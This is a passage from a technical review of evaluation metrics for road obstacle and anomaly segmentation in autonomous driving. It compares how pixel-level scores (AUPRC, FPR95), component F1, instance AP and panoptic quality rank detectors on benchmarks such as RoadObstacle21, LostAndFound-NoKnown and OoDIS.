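| UNO-SAM2 | 90.21 | 15.45 | 0.44 |
| JSR-Net | 87.01 | 9.98 | −4.59 |

JSR-Net, which reconstructs parts of the image and compares them with the original, has a respectable AUPRC but makes more than five errors for every true object. UNO-SAM2, which tracks its detections through the video with SAM 2, has the best MOTA but only a third of PixOOD's component F1.

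MOTA depends on the tracker as well as the detector, so it doesn't measure detection alone. UNO-SAM2 also uses future frames, which a car doesn't have while driving. Varghese and colleagues attribute their poor result to their tracker, which matches objects by overlap and loses those that move far between frames.

Labelling every eighth frame also leaves gaps of 0.32 seconds. Most phantom obstacles in the simulated attacks on laser scanners were briefer than that, and a false obstacle that brief could appear and vanish between two labelled frames.

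### Areas that do not count

The scored share of the image ranges from 96% on RoadAnomaly21 to 15% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where marking every house and tree as an obstacle does not lower a detector's score.

To see what this leaves out, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, scored the same detectors on Lost and Found in two ways. PixOOD learns what the known classes look like and flags pixels that resemble none of them. The paper speeds up PixOOD for use in vehicles and tests it with image features from two pretrained networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The standard scoring uses only the road area, while the full-frame scoring removes all ignore labels.

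| | AUPRC, road only | AUPRC, full frame | FPR95, road only | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD with DINOv2 | 87.46 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 70.49 |
| PixOOD with DINOv3 | 78.86 | 0.31 | 14.61 | 62.11 |

An AUPRC of 0.20% is hardly better than random, since obstacles make up about 0.12% of the full frame. De Martino and colleagues conclude that the standard protocol overestimates performance in real deployment. They also state that Lost and Found, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan score only the road region.

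That statement is correct for RoadObstacle21 and the original Lost and Found dataset. It is wrong for RoadAnomaly21 and does not fit Fishyscapes LostAndFound, where 81% of the pixels in the validation images count.

Full-frame scores on Lost and Found can also penalize a detector for finding real objects. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), which introduced road inpainting, reports that the annotators labelled only the central objects, so trash cans, fences and poles at the side count as background. The same wooden pallet is an obstacle in front of the car but background when it leans against a wall, where flagging it counts as a false positive. De Martino and colleagues, however, chose the dataset because they consider its labels complete for the whole image.

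Unlabelled objects cannot explain most of the collapse, though. Removing the ignore labels adds normal pixels but no obstacle pixels, so the score threshold for 95% recall stays the same. If the road takes up the same share of the image as in LostAndFound-NoKnown, an FPR95 of 70.49 means that PixOOD with DINOv2 marks about 83% of the pixels outside the road at that threshold. Pallets and trash cans don't cover that much of a street scene, so the detector must also be marking buildings, vegetation and sky, although its training classes include them.

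This failure seems to be specific to the detector and the dataset, because other results on nearly complete images are much better. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, which consists of relabelled Lost and Found images, SynBoost has an AUPRC of 64.9, and the Mahalanobis method has an FPR95 of 8.7. De Martino and colleagues also tested PixOOD on full frames of railway scenes with digitally inserted obstacles, after training it on railway images. Its best AUPRC was 56.75, with an FPR95 of 29.77. Inserted obstacles may be easier to spot than real ones, but the gap between 56.75 and 0.20 is too wide for that alone to explain.

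Whether pixels marked as anomalous outside the road matter depends on the rest of the car's software, which can discard them if another network supplies the road area. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* does something similar with the network's own classes, setting the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently recognises a background class other than road, such as sky or building. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, this step lowers FPR95 from 24.07 to 9.46 and leaves AUPRC almost unchanged (68.95 and 69.41). Most of that improvement would not show up on RoadObstacle21, because the pixels it affects are excluded from its evaluation.

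Road-only scoring also assumes a perfect road outline, taken from the labels, whereas real outlines have errors. Varghese and colleagues found that SAM 2's road area tends to stop a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails, which leaves thin false components along the edge, so they widen the area by 10 pixels to remove them. A larger error could cut off a roadside obstacle completely. The detector's score on RoadObstacle21 would not change, because the benchmark scores the obstacle inside the labelled road, even if the car's own software would not have searched there.

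## Comparing methods: how rankings change between metric families

Each pixel-level or object-level metric in a results table ranks the detectors separately. In 2021, these rankings mostly agreed. Today they still agree on weak detectors but differ on strong ones.

### The 2021 results

In the first results that Chan and colleagues published, Maximized Entropy led under both metric families. On RoadAnomaly21, it had the best AUPRC (85.5), FPR95 (15.0), mean sIoU (49.2), mean PPV (39.5) and component F1 (34.5). On RoadObstacle21, it led on all of these metrics except mean sIoU, where road inpainting scored higher (57.6 against 47.9).

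Embedding density's rank changed the most between metrics. On RoadObstacle21, it came last of eleven methods on AUPRC (0.8) but fourth on mean sIoU (35.6). Marking almost the whole road would not explain this sIoU, because each image would then contain one huge patch and every obstacle would have an sIoU near zero. Its best pixel F1 was also only 2.0%, and a mask with that score can contain at most about 99 times as many pixels as the obstacles, or roughly 30% of the scored area.

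Embedding density's mask consists of many separate patches. At τ = 0.50, 11,037 of them count as false, while at τ = 0.25 the method finds 243 of the 388 obstacles. Mean sIoU doesn't count the false patches, but component F1 does, and embedding density ranks ninth on it with 2.4. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the road surfaces, because the method learns what features look like in Cityscapes and many surfaces in RoadObstacle21 look unusual by comparison. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose streets resemble those of Cityscapes, the method's AUPRC is 61.7, the fourth best.

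LostAndFound-NoKnown is also where the order of the top three depends on the column:

| | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 83.0 | 35.7 | 49.2 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| SynBoost | 81.8 | 4.6 | 37.2 | 72.3 | 53.0 |
| Maximized Entropy | 77.9 | 9.7 | 45.9 | 63.1 | 55.0 |

Road inpainting has the best AUPRC, mean sIoU and component F1, while SynBoost has the best FPR95 and mean PPV. Maximized Entropy is not the best on any metric, but it has a higher component F1 than SynBoost despite a lower AUPRC. The three component F1 scores are within four points of each other, and removing the size filter reverses their order, so none of these detectors is clearly the best at finding objects.

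### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. For n detectors, with d the difference between a detector's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

The table compares the rankings by AUPRC and by component F1. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. We calculated the correlations from the scores published in Chan et al. (2021) and Shoeb et al. (2025).

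| Test set and year of the table | Detectors | ρ between AUPRC and component F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21, 2021 | all 10 | 0.96 |
| RoadObstacle21, 2021 | all 11 | 0.93 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, 2021 | all 10 | 0.93 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, 2021 | all 11 | 0.92 |
| RoadObstacle21, 2025 | all 25 | 0.92 |
| RoadObstacle21, 2025 | 10 highest on AUPRC | 0.20 |
| RoadObstacle21, 2025 | other 15 | 0.97 |
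| LostAndFound-NoKnown, 2025 | all 16 | 0.74 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, 2025 | 10 highest on AUPRC | 0.13 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, 2025 | other 6 | 1.00 |

Maximized Entropy has two different values of component F1, because the old and new rules count false components differently. The choice of rule hardly matters here. Using the newer values for the methods that have both lowers the correlation for all 25 detectors from 0.92 to 0.91. The values for the ten highest do not change, because no method with both old and new values is among the ten on RoadObstacle21.

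Pixel-level and object-level metrics agree on the weakest detectors. If a detector scores large areas of clear road higher than the obstacles, no threshold gives a good mask, so it does badly on both. A detector with a good score map can still produce a poor mask.

FPR95 can disagree with component F1 even more than AUPRC does. The FPR95 and component F1 rankings correlate at 0.88 over all 25 detectors on RoadObstacle21, but at only 0.25 over all 16 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Much of the gap comes from LR, which ranks first on component F1 there but last on FPR95, with an FPR95 of 100. Without LR, the correlation rises to 0.51. RbA also ranks differently on the two metrics, second on component F1 and twelfth on FPR95.

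### A narrow range of AUPRC

The low values among strong detectors arise partly because their AUPRC scores are close together. The top ten detectors on RoadObstacle21 have AUPRC between 87.10 and 95.12, while their component F1 ranges from 43.30 to 78.40. Small differences therefore decide the AUPRC ranking, and noise in them can change the order.

Varghese and colleagues compare the same seven methods on two video test sets, so we can check how rankings change between metric families. SOS contains street obstacle videos, and WOS (Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences) shows moving objects such as dogs, rolling balls and skateboards.

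| | Range of AUPRC | Range of component F1 | ρ between the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 85.20 to 94.76 | 9.98 to 53.58 | −0.07 |
| WOS | 59.66 to 97.57 | 2.11 to 48.52 | 0.86 |

On SOS, the methods have similar AUPRC scores, and the benchmark's baseline ranks last on AUPRC but second on component F1. On WOS, AUPRC scores span 38 points and the two rankings mostly agree. This is consistent with pixel-level and object-level rankings differing more when AUPRC scores are near the maximum, though the comparison covers only seven methods.

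The top detectors' scores are also less certain than reporting them to two decimals implies. Shoeb and colleagues give RbA the highest AUPRC on RoadObstacle21, 95.12. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists it at 91.80 on the same test set, presumably for a different variant. With that score, RbA would rank sixth.

The small number of detectors also limits the comparison. With ten detectors, two unrelated rankings have a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 95% of the time, so 0.20 and 0.13 cannot be distinguished from zero or from moderate agreement. A single detector can also have a large effect. Without UEM, the correlation for the other nine detectors in the RoadObstacle21 group is 0.57.

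Among the six detectors on RoadObstacle21 with an AUPRC above 90, the correlation between AUPRC and component F1 is −0.89, so the two metrics rank them in nearly opposite orders. A narrow range of AUPRC would instead produce a random order. The group is very small and the cutoff of 90 was chosen after seeing the data, but the differences in component F1 within the group are too large to ignore.

### The ten strongest detectors on RoadObstacle21

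The table lists the ten detectors in order of AUPRC, with their ranks among all 25. UNO, EAM and CSL are built on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts masks for whole regions and then gives each mask a class. CSL combines region proposals with per-pixel predictions. "Stand-ins" are the substitute unknown objects that some methods use in training.

| | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 | Rank by AUPRC | Rank by F1 |
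|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12 | 0.08 | 53.34 | 59.08 | 57.44 | 1 | 5 |
| UEM | 94.38 | 0.10 | 57.90 | 41.20 | 43.30 | 2 | 13 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22 | 0.20 | 55.72 | 75.42 | 68.15 | 3 | 4 |
| UNO | 93.19 | 0.16 | 70.97 | 72.17 | 77.65 | 4 | 2 |
| EAM | 92.87 | 0.52 | 65.85 | 76.50 | 75.58 | 5 | 3 |
| LR | 92.00 | 0.20 | 62.90 | 81.90 | 78.40 | 6 | 1 |
| PixOOD | 88.90 | 0.30 | 42.68 | 57.49 | 50.82 | 7 | 8 |
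| UEM, generative | 88.30 | 0.40 | 42.60 | 59.20 | 50.90 | 8 | 7 |
| RbA without stand-ins | 87.85 | 3.33 | 47.44 | 56.16 | 50.42 | 9 | 10 |
| CSL | 87.10 | 0.67 | 44.70 | 53.13 | 51.02 | 10 | 6 |

RbA, UEM and Mask2Anomaly have similar mean sIoU, between 53 and 58, so they cover the real obstacles about equally well. Their component F1 scores are 57, 43 and 68, and they rank in the same order by mean PPV. The three methods therefore differ mainly in how much of what they mark is not an obstacle.

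UEM is the clearest case. It ranks fourth of 25 on mean sIoU but fifteenth on mean PPV, so its low component F1 comes almost entirely from false or loose patches rather than missed obstacles. A rough calculation shows how such patches can have little effect on the pixel metrics. A detector that finds 233 of the 388 obstacles and has an F1 of 43.3% at some τ must have about 455 false components, or 1.4 per image. If each covers 50 pixels, the smallest size the filter keeps, they cover about 23,000 pixels in total. That is less than 0.01% of the clear road in the test set, too little to change the rounded FPR95. If these pixels scored below the top-scoring half of the obstacle pixels, they would lower AUPRC by less than two points.

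The two versions of UEM rank in opposite orders on pixel-level metrics and on two of the three object-level metrics. Both score a pixel with a ratio that compares its fit to a model of unknown objects with its fit to the known classes. The generative version estimates the two sides with density models, and the standard version uses a classifier. According to Shoeb and colleagues, UEM's developers found that the standard version performed better. It leads on AUPRC (94.38 against 88.30), FPR95 and mean sIoU, but the generative version has the higher mean PPV (59.20 against 41.20) and a component F1 that is 7.6 points higher. Someone who compared the versions by AUPRC alone would choose the one with more false or loosely fitting patches.

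A large change in rank can also reflect a small difference in score. CSL ranks tenth on AUPRC and sixth on component F1, but only 0.6 points separate sixth place from tenth on component F1.

### False patches on one test set, coverage on the other

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, PixOOD has the highest AUPRC (85.07) but ranks ninth of sixteen methods on component F1 (44.41). LR is second on AUPRC (83.70) and first on component F1 (72.60). RbA rises from seventh on AUPRC to second on component F1, and DenseHybrid rises from eighth to third.

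PixOOD fails here in the opposite way to UEM on RoadObstacle21. Its mean PPV of 78.47 is the second highest, so most of what it marks is part of an obstacle. Its mean sIoU of 30.18 ranks eleventh of sixteen, so it misses many obstacles or covers them poorly. Its high AUPRC probably comes from the large obstacles. PixOOD also takes its features from image patches rather than single pixels, which probably makes patch-sized obstacles hard to outline.

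The next table compares how well three metrics reproduce the component F1 ranking of the ten detectors with the highest AUPRC on each test set (own calculation).

| ρ with the ranking by component F1 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Mean sIoU | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Mean PPV | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Component F1 is computed from the same values as mean sIoU and mean PPV, so some correlation is inevitable. The correlation is stronger with mean PPV on RoadObstacle21 and with mean sIoU on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

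The groups contain different detectors, and only RbA, UEM, LR and PixOOD are in both. These four show the same change, though. From RoadObstacle21 to LostAndFound-NoKnown, the mean PPV of each one rises and its mean sIoU falls:

| | Mean PPV, RoadObstacle21 | Mean PPV, LostAndFound-NoKnown | Mean sIoU, RoadObstacle21 | Mean sIoU, LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 59.08 | 68.90 | 53.34 | 45.56 |
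| UEM | 41.20 | 55.77 | 57.90 | 39.49 |
| LR | 81.90 | 95.90 | 62.90 | 49.70 |
| PixOOD | 57.49 | 78.47 | 42.68 | 30.18 |

Shoeb and colleagues say that LostAndFound-NoKnown has the same lighting, camera settings and location as Cityscapes, on which most of these networks were trained. Its ordinary road is therefore unlikely to cause false alarms. RoadObstacle21 has gravel, snow and wet asphalt, so detectors differ more in how often they mistake the road for an obstacle. A ranking reversal on one test set therefore doesn't reliably predict reversals on another.

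### Do mask-based networks explain the reversals?

Shoeb and colleagues write that five of the top seven methods depend on Mask2Former. This is correct when methods are ranked by component F1, but their table is sorted by AUPRC, and in that order the count is four. Either count suggests a reason the rankings differ. A network that predicts masks for whole regions might produce more compact anomalous regions than one that classifies each pixel separately, which would raise component F1 but not AUPRC.

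Architecture alone does not explain why rankings change between pixel-level and object-level metrics. On RoadObstacle21, PixOOD, the generative UEM, RbA trained without stand-in anomalies, CSL and DenseHybrid all have an AUPRC between 87.08 and 88.90 and a component F1 between 50.42 and 51.02. Only RbA and CSL use Mask2Former.

Network size doesn't explain the differences either. RbA, UNO and EAM all use a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) with about 200 million parameters, but RbA's component F1 is 18 to 20 points lower than UNO's and EAM's.

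A better candidate is whether a method judges the unknown object as a whole. RbA does not, although it starts from masks. Mask2Former outputs a set of soft masks, each with a probability for every known class. For one pixel, RbA adds up, over all masks, the mask's value at that pixel times the mask's probability for class k. With q(k) for this sum, the anomaly score is

RbA = − Σ tanh(q(k)), summed over the known classes k

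A pixel gets a high anomaly score if no mask for a known class covers it with high confidence. Each pixel is again scored separately, and a wet patch of road that no mask covers with high confidence also gets a high score.

UNO adds a query for unknown objects. The network learns to turn each query into one mask, so an obstacle can get a mask of its own. EAM combines region-level and pixel-level anomaly scores, and Mask2Anomaly trains the network to separate the masks of known classes from those of stand-in objects. LR does not use Mask2Former, but it classifies each SAM segment as a whole.

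These four have component F1 values of 68 to 78, compared with 57 for RbA and 43 for UEM. The evidence favours methods that make decisions about regions, but it comes from six detectors that also differ in backbone, training data and much else. All six were trained with stand-in objects, so the use of such objects cannot explain the ranking.

Region-level detection did not ensure good component scores on the video dataset SOS. UNO-SAM2, which builds on UNO, has the second-lowest component F1 of the seven methods (15.45).

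### Fragmented score maps

Another common explanation is that scoring pixels one by one breaks objects into pieces. *OoDDINO* identifies this fragmentation and the use of a single threshold for the whole image as main weaknesses of existing methods. It applies separate thresholds inside and outside the regions that an object detector flags as possible anomalies.

Component F1 ignores fragmentation on an obstacle unless the size filter deletes the pieces, so this fragmentation can hardly cause the ranking reversals. However, each fragment on clear road that survives the filter counts as a false component. UEM's low mean PPV on RoadObstacle21 is consistent with such false components, although loose patches around real obstacles could also lower it.

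Cleaning up predicted patches can remove much of the scatter. Maximized Entropy includes such a step, called meta-classification, in which a second model judges which predicted segments are false and removes them. Shoeb and colleagues also trained a version of Maximized Entropy on a newer backbone, DINOv2, without this step:

| On RoadObstacle21 | AUPRC | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
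| Original, with meta-classification | 85.07 | 47.87 | 62.64 | 48.51 |
| DINOv2, without meta-classification | 81.51 | 46.11 | 36.16 | 38.92 |

AUPRC and mean sIoU barely change, but mean PPV drops by 26 points. The backbone also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meta-classification, though PPV is where one would expect a loss.

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the DINOv2 version scores higher than the original on both AUPRC (85.42 against 77.90) and component F1 (58.80 against 49.92). Its AUPRC would put it at the top of the survey's table, ahead of PixOOD. False patches are apparently less of a problem on those roads, as the earlier comparison of the four detectors also suggests.

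### Masks that do not come from the score map alone

The benchmark lets teams submit their own masks, so the AUPRC and component F1 in one table row may come from different outputs. Varghese and colleagues, for example, compute AUPRC on the unfiltered score map and component F1 on their filtered masks.

| On RoadObstacle21 | AUPRC | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEM | 94.38 | 57.90 | 41.20 | 43.30 |
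| Varghese and colleagues | 51.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.2 |

The two detectors have nearly the same component F1, but UEM's score map is far better, with an AUPRC 43 points higher. The same filters might well improve UEM's masks considerably.

The method of Varghese and colleagues also has a higher component F1 than SynBoost, although its AUPRC is about 20 points lower. SynBoost's component F1 is 40.4 even under the newer counting rule. The method of Varghese and colleagues is a complete system with filters, while SynBoost is a score map with the benchmark's default processing, so the higher F1 does not show that SAM 2's road confidence finds obstacles better than SynBoost does.

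The survey's tables show each method's type and whether it was trained with stand-ins, but not whether the team submitted its own masks. Some of the ranking reversals in the tables may therefore come from the masks alone. LR builds its mask from whole segments as part of the method, so its score map is hard to separate from its post-processing.

### The anomaly track

RoadAnomaly21 shows a similar reversal. In *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, the comparison from the public leaderboard includes these results, with the standings of the paper's own detector, ContMAV, dated 31 January 2024:

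| | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 94.5 | 4.6 | 64.9 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| Maskomaly | 93.4 | 6.9 | 55.4 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| ContMAV | 90.2 | 3.8 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| DenseHybrid | 78.0 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 24.1 | 31.1 |

ContMAV ranked first on the whole leaderboard for FPR95, mean PPV and component F1, but fourth for AUPRC and sixth for mean sIoU. It beat RbA by almost 12 points on component F1 but trailed it by 4 points on AUPRC and 10 on mean sIoU.

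ContMAV and DenseHybrid cover the real anomalies almost equally well, with mean sIoU values of 54.5 and 54.2, but ContMAV's component F1 is twice as high. The difference comes from mean PPV, which is 61.9 for ContMAV and 24.1 for DenseHybrid.

A possible reason is how ContMAV computes its score. It averages two anomaly scores between 0 and 1, each from a separate branch of the network. One branch measures how far a pixel's features lie from the typical features of the known classes. The other measures how short the pixel's feature vector is, since training pushes the vectors of unknown pixels towards zero. The paper uses a threshold of 0.6 for the average, so even if one branch gives a score of 1, the other score must exceed 0.2 for the pixel to enter the mask. Neither branch can therefore create a false patch alone. The 0.2 minimum applies only if the submitted masks used the 0.6 threshold,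 but averaging dampens the errors of a single branch at any threshold.

These standings are out of date. For example, UNO outperforms all four detectors above on the same track, with an AUPRC of 96.33 and an FPR95 of 1.98 in the table by Mu and colleagues.

### What recent papers report

Several recent papers report both pixel-level and object-level metrics, including Shoeb and colleagues, Laskar (2025), *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), and Varghese and colleagues (2026). Laskar found a high correlation between component F1 and AUPRC, possibly because the AUPRC values in that comparison were more spread out than those of the strongest entries on RoadObstacle21.

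Other 2026 papers use only pixel metrics. Mu and colleagues use AUPRC (which they call AP), AUROC and FPR95. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three in its SegmentMeIfYouCan results, as does *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) in its evaluation. Of the seven papers discussed here, four report both families and three report only pixel metrics, but these papers cannot establish how common each practice is. The benchmark's software computes both families for any labeled dataset, so a lack of tools does not explain why some papers omit component metrics.

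The omission matters because each of these three papers addresses a problem that component metrics would measure. Mu and colleagues criticise pixel-wise methods for "fragmented noise" and give their network, LARAD, dedicated queries that produce anomaly masks. He and colleagues aim to suppress false alarms on sky and vegetation by aligning image features with text descriptions of the known classes.

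Yan and Elger's method decides component by component. It finds gaps in the predicted road surface, crops each connected gap, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether the crop shows a known class. If CLIP is more than 80% confident that it does, all pixels in the gap get a score of 0.05. Otherwise they get 0.99. Component counts would directly show how many false obstacles this check removes and whether it also removes real ones.

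Their SegmentMeIfYouCan results also come from the validation sets, so their AUPRC of 93.15 for the obstacle task is not comparable with the scores for UNO (93.19) and EAM (92.87) in the survey's table. The obstacle validation set has only 30 images, and maximum softmax has an AUPRC of 43.40 on it in their comparison, against 15.72 on the test set.

Rankings can change even between pixel metrics. Of the nine detectors with a result on the obstacle task, LARAD ranks seventh on AUPRC (90.61) but ties for second on FPR95 (0.07). On RoadObstacle21, VL-Anomaly (He et al.) trails Mask2Anomaly on AUPRC (91.0 against 93.3) and FPR95 (0.6 against 0.2) but leads on AUROC (99.7 against 99.1).

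On RoadAnomaly21, He et al. report an FPR95 of 14.6 and an AUROC of 99.7 for Mask2Anomaly, which cannot both describe the same score map. At that FPR95, the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels each rank below at least 14.6% of the normal ones. At least 0.7% of all pairs of an anomalous and a normal pixel are then in the wrong order, so AUROC can be at most 99.3. VL-Anomaly's apparent tie with Mask2Anomaly at an AUROC of 99.7 is therefore unreliable.

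LARAD has the highest AUPRC on the anomaly track in Mu and colleagues' table, at 96.59 against 96.33 for UNO. This lead of 0.26 points is little evidence that LARAD finds more objects, because on RoadObstacle21 the AUPRC values of Mask2Anomaly and UNO differ by 0.03 points while their component F1 values differ by 9.5.

Mu and colleagues also take the FPR95 of 0.07 on the obstacle task as evidence of "highly reliable handling of small-profile anomalies". FPR95 cannot support this, since the 5% of anomalous pixels that a detector may miss could include dozens of small obstacles. They also attribute LARAD's lower AUPRC on Fishyscapes LostAndFound (77.81, against 93.55 for PixOOD) to its limited sensitivity to very small, isolated obstacles, which suggests the opposite. The number of missed obstacles at a stated τ would show how serious this weakness is.

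## Other ways of scoring whole objects

Component F1 requires a finished mask, depends on a size filter and does not reward separating neighbouring objects. Each alternative below changes at least one of these properties.

### Instance average precision

Nekrasov and colleagues score detectors in their OoDIS benchmark by instance average precision (instance AP), a common score for finding individual objects in photographs. It differs from the pixel-level average precision that this text calls AUPRC. The detector has to output a list of objects, each with its own mask and a confidence value. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

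1. Set an IoU threshold, starting at 0.50.
2. Go through the predictions from the most to the least confident. Match each one to a true object if their IoU passes the threshold and no earlier prediction has taken that object. Otherwise, count the prediction as false.
3. Compute precision and recall after each prediction, and take the area under the resulting curve. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, this area is AP50.
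4. Repeat for 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95, and average the ten areas.

The evaluator therefore does not need a score threshold δ or the benchmark's size filter, and OoDIS scores objects as small as 10 pixels. The confidence values matter a great deal, as the three detectors in the invented example show. Detector 1 misses the brick, Detector 2 reports ten false spots, and Detector 3 reports one false spot.

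| | Component F1 | AP50 if the false objects have the lowest confidence | AP50 if they have the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detector 2 | 0.286 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Detector 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.58 |

False objects don't lower the score if the detector is less confident in them than in every correct detection. This is reasonable if the car's confidence threshold can be set well, but it also lets a detector raise its score by adding many low-confidence guesses. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore also report the number of predictions per image.

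OoDIS had to relabel the test sets object by object to use instance AP. The 262 components of RoadAnomaly21 became 739 objects. RoadObstacle21 went from 388 components to 557 objects, but this comparison is misleading because the components come from 327 images and the objects from 412. Chan and colleagues kept the same number of images, 85 taken at night or in bad weather, out of their main results, so part of the increase probably comes from those images.

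OoDIS compares three methods. UGainS takes RbA's score map, picks points in the high-scoring regions and prompts SAM to outline an object at each point. Mask2Anomaly treats connected components of its score map as objects, after removing likely false positives. U3HS groups the pixels of uncertain regions by learned features and trains without stand-in anomalies. The table gives their instance AP in percent.

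| | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 27.14 | 11.42 | 27.22 | 25.19 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.73 | 4.78 | 17.23 | 13.73 |
| U3HS | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

UGainS, which builds on RbA, scores higher than Mask2Anomaly, reversing an earlier ranking. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, Mask2Anomaly's component F1 on RoadObstacle21 is about 11 points higher than RbA's. SAM's outlines probably explain much of the change, although the two comparisons use different masks and partly different images.

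The gap between UGainS and Mask2Anomaly comes mainly from small objects. For objects below 1,000 pixels, UGainS has an AP of 8.50 and Mask2Anomaly 1.32. Between 1,000 and 10,000 pixels they are close (34.43 and 30.29), and above 10,000 pixels Mask2Anomaly leads by 32.19 to 17.41.

Instance AP penalizes imprecise outlines heavily. The mask that was one pixel too wide all around a brick of 10 by 10 pixels passed nine of the eleven values of τ under component F1, but it passes only four of the ten IoU thresholds here, which gives an AP of 0.4. A low AP can therefore come from missed objects, imprecise outlines or both, so AP50 is the better column for someone who mainly wants to know what a detector found. UGainS has a mean AP50 of 42.81.

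The same caution applies to recall. In a second version of the task, detectors output boxes instead of masks. With up to 100 boxes per image, UGainS has a recall of 41.45%, averaged over IoU thresholds. Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that methods overlook most objects, but the real share is probably smaller than this figure implies, because an object with a loose box counts as overlooked at the stricter thresholds. UGainS also makes 12.4 predictions per image in a test set with 2.2 objects per image.

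The mean column weights every image equally. RoadAnomaly21 has 739 of the 1,735 objects but only 100 of the 787 images, so this set, where objects are hardest to separate, gets 13% of the weight in the mean.

Detectors that output only a score map need an extra step to produce objects. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas et al., 2026) describes one that requires no retraining. The method thresholds the score map at the value that gives the best pixel F1 on validation images, finds the connected components, and replaces each component with masks from SAM 3. It starts with the mask that best matches the whole component, provided the IoU is at least 0.5, then adds masks that each cover at least 10% of what remains. Each mask's confidence is the mean anomaly score inside it. The paper reports the best results so far on OoDIS.

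One component can yield several objects, but the rule seems better suited to two touching boxes than to a flock of ten similar sheep. No single sheep has an IoU near 0.5 with the whole component, so the first step can only select a mask that covers much of the flock.

### Whether separate objects matter

Nekrasov and colleagues object to how sIoU groups anomalies. They argue that a system has to tell individual objects apart to judge how a scene may develop, for example when cows or sheep stand on the road. Chan and colleagues had called the notion of individual objects "not relevant" to finding anomalous regions. Matthias Rottmann is an author of both papers.

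Component labels and instance labels can count objects differently, as two invented cases show. In the first, ten sheep of 1,000 pixels each stand so close together that their labels touch, so they form one true component in the component labels but ten objects in the instance labels. In the second, a cow stands behind a signpost, with 620 visible pixels on one side and 380 on the other. It forms two components in the component labels but presumably one object in the instance labels.

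| What the detector outputs | Component F1 | Instance AP |
|---|---|---|
| Flock: one patch over all ten sheep | 1 | 0 |
| Flock: ten exact outlines | 1 | 1 |
| Flock: nine exact outlines, one sheep missed | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cow: both parts as one object | 1 | 1 |
| Cow: each part as its own object | 1 | 0.3, or 0.15 if the smaller part has the higher confidence |

Component F1 is the same in all five rows. For braking, that is right in four of them, because the car detects where the animals are. The exception is the flock with a missed sheep. That sheep is only a tenth of its component, so missing it doesn't change component F1, even though the car may not detect part of the flock.

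Instance AP is unreasonable in the opposite way. A patch that covers the whole flock perfectly scores 0, the same as no detection, and so does an obstacle covered only by small separate pieces, even though a car that received either output would still stop.

The objection to sIoU also holds only for objects that touch or nearly touch. Suppose the ten sheep stand apart, with 3,000 pixels of road between them, and one patch covers everything. Each sheep's denominator then includes all 3,000 road pixels, so every sIoU is 1,000/4,000 = 0.25, just too low to pass the lowest τ. Component F1 is therefore 0, as is instance AP. With only 200 pixels of road in the gaps, every sIoU would be 0.83 and component F1 would be 1.

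*Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* takes the sensible middle position that a yes-or-no mask may be enough to make a car stop or slow down, but that tracking objects and predicting their behaviour require individual objects. The dispute has little practical effect on RoadObstacle21, because lost cargo does not move and most scenes contain only one or two objects. It matters more for RoadAnomaly21, where animals appear in two-thirds of the images. Neither side has tested whether separating the objects changes what a car does.

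### Panoptic quality

For the plain anomaly task, *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* keeps the SegmentMeIfYouCan metrics and leaves out AUROC, because two models with equal values can differ substantially in how clearly they separate known from unknown pixels. For separate unknown objects, it uses panoptic quality (PQ):

PQ = sum of the IoUs of all matched pairs / (TP + ½ · FP + ½ · FN)

A predicted object and a true object form a pair if their IoU is above 0.5. TP is the number of pairs, FP the number of unmatched predictions and FN the number of unmatched true objects. PQ does not use confidence values, so a false object counts the same whether its confidence is high or low. However, the detector must output a single set of objects, and a poorly chosen confidence threshold lowers PQ.

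The families of scores can diverge widely on one test set. On PANIC, a set of street images from Bonn with over 4,000 labelled unknown objects, the paper's detector, Con2MAV, has an AUPRC of 95.7 but an FPR95 of 35.3, a component F1 of 31.2 and a PQ of 21.6. Its matched objects have a mean IoU of 72.4%, so the low PQ comes mostly from missed and false objects. Another method, Prior2Former, reaches a PQ of 52.9.

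### Per-region overlap

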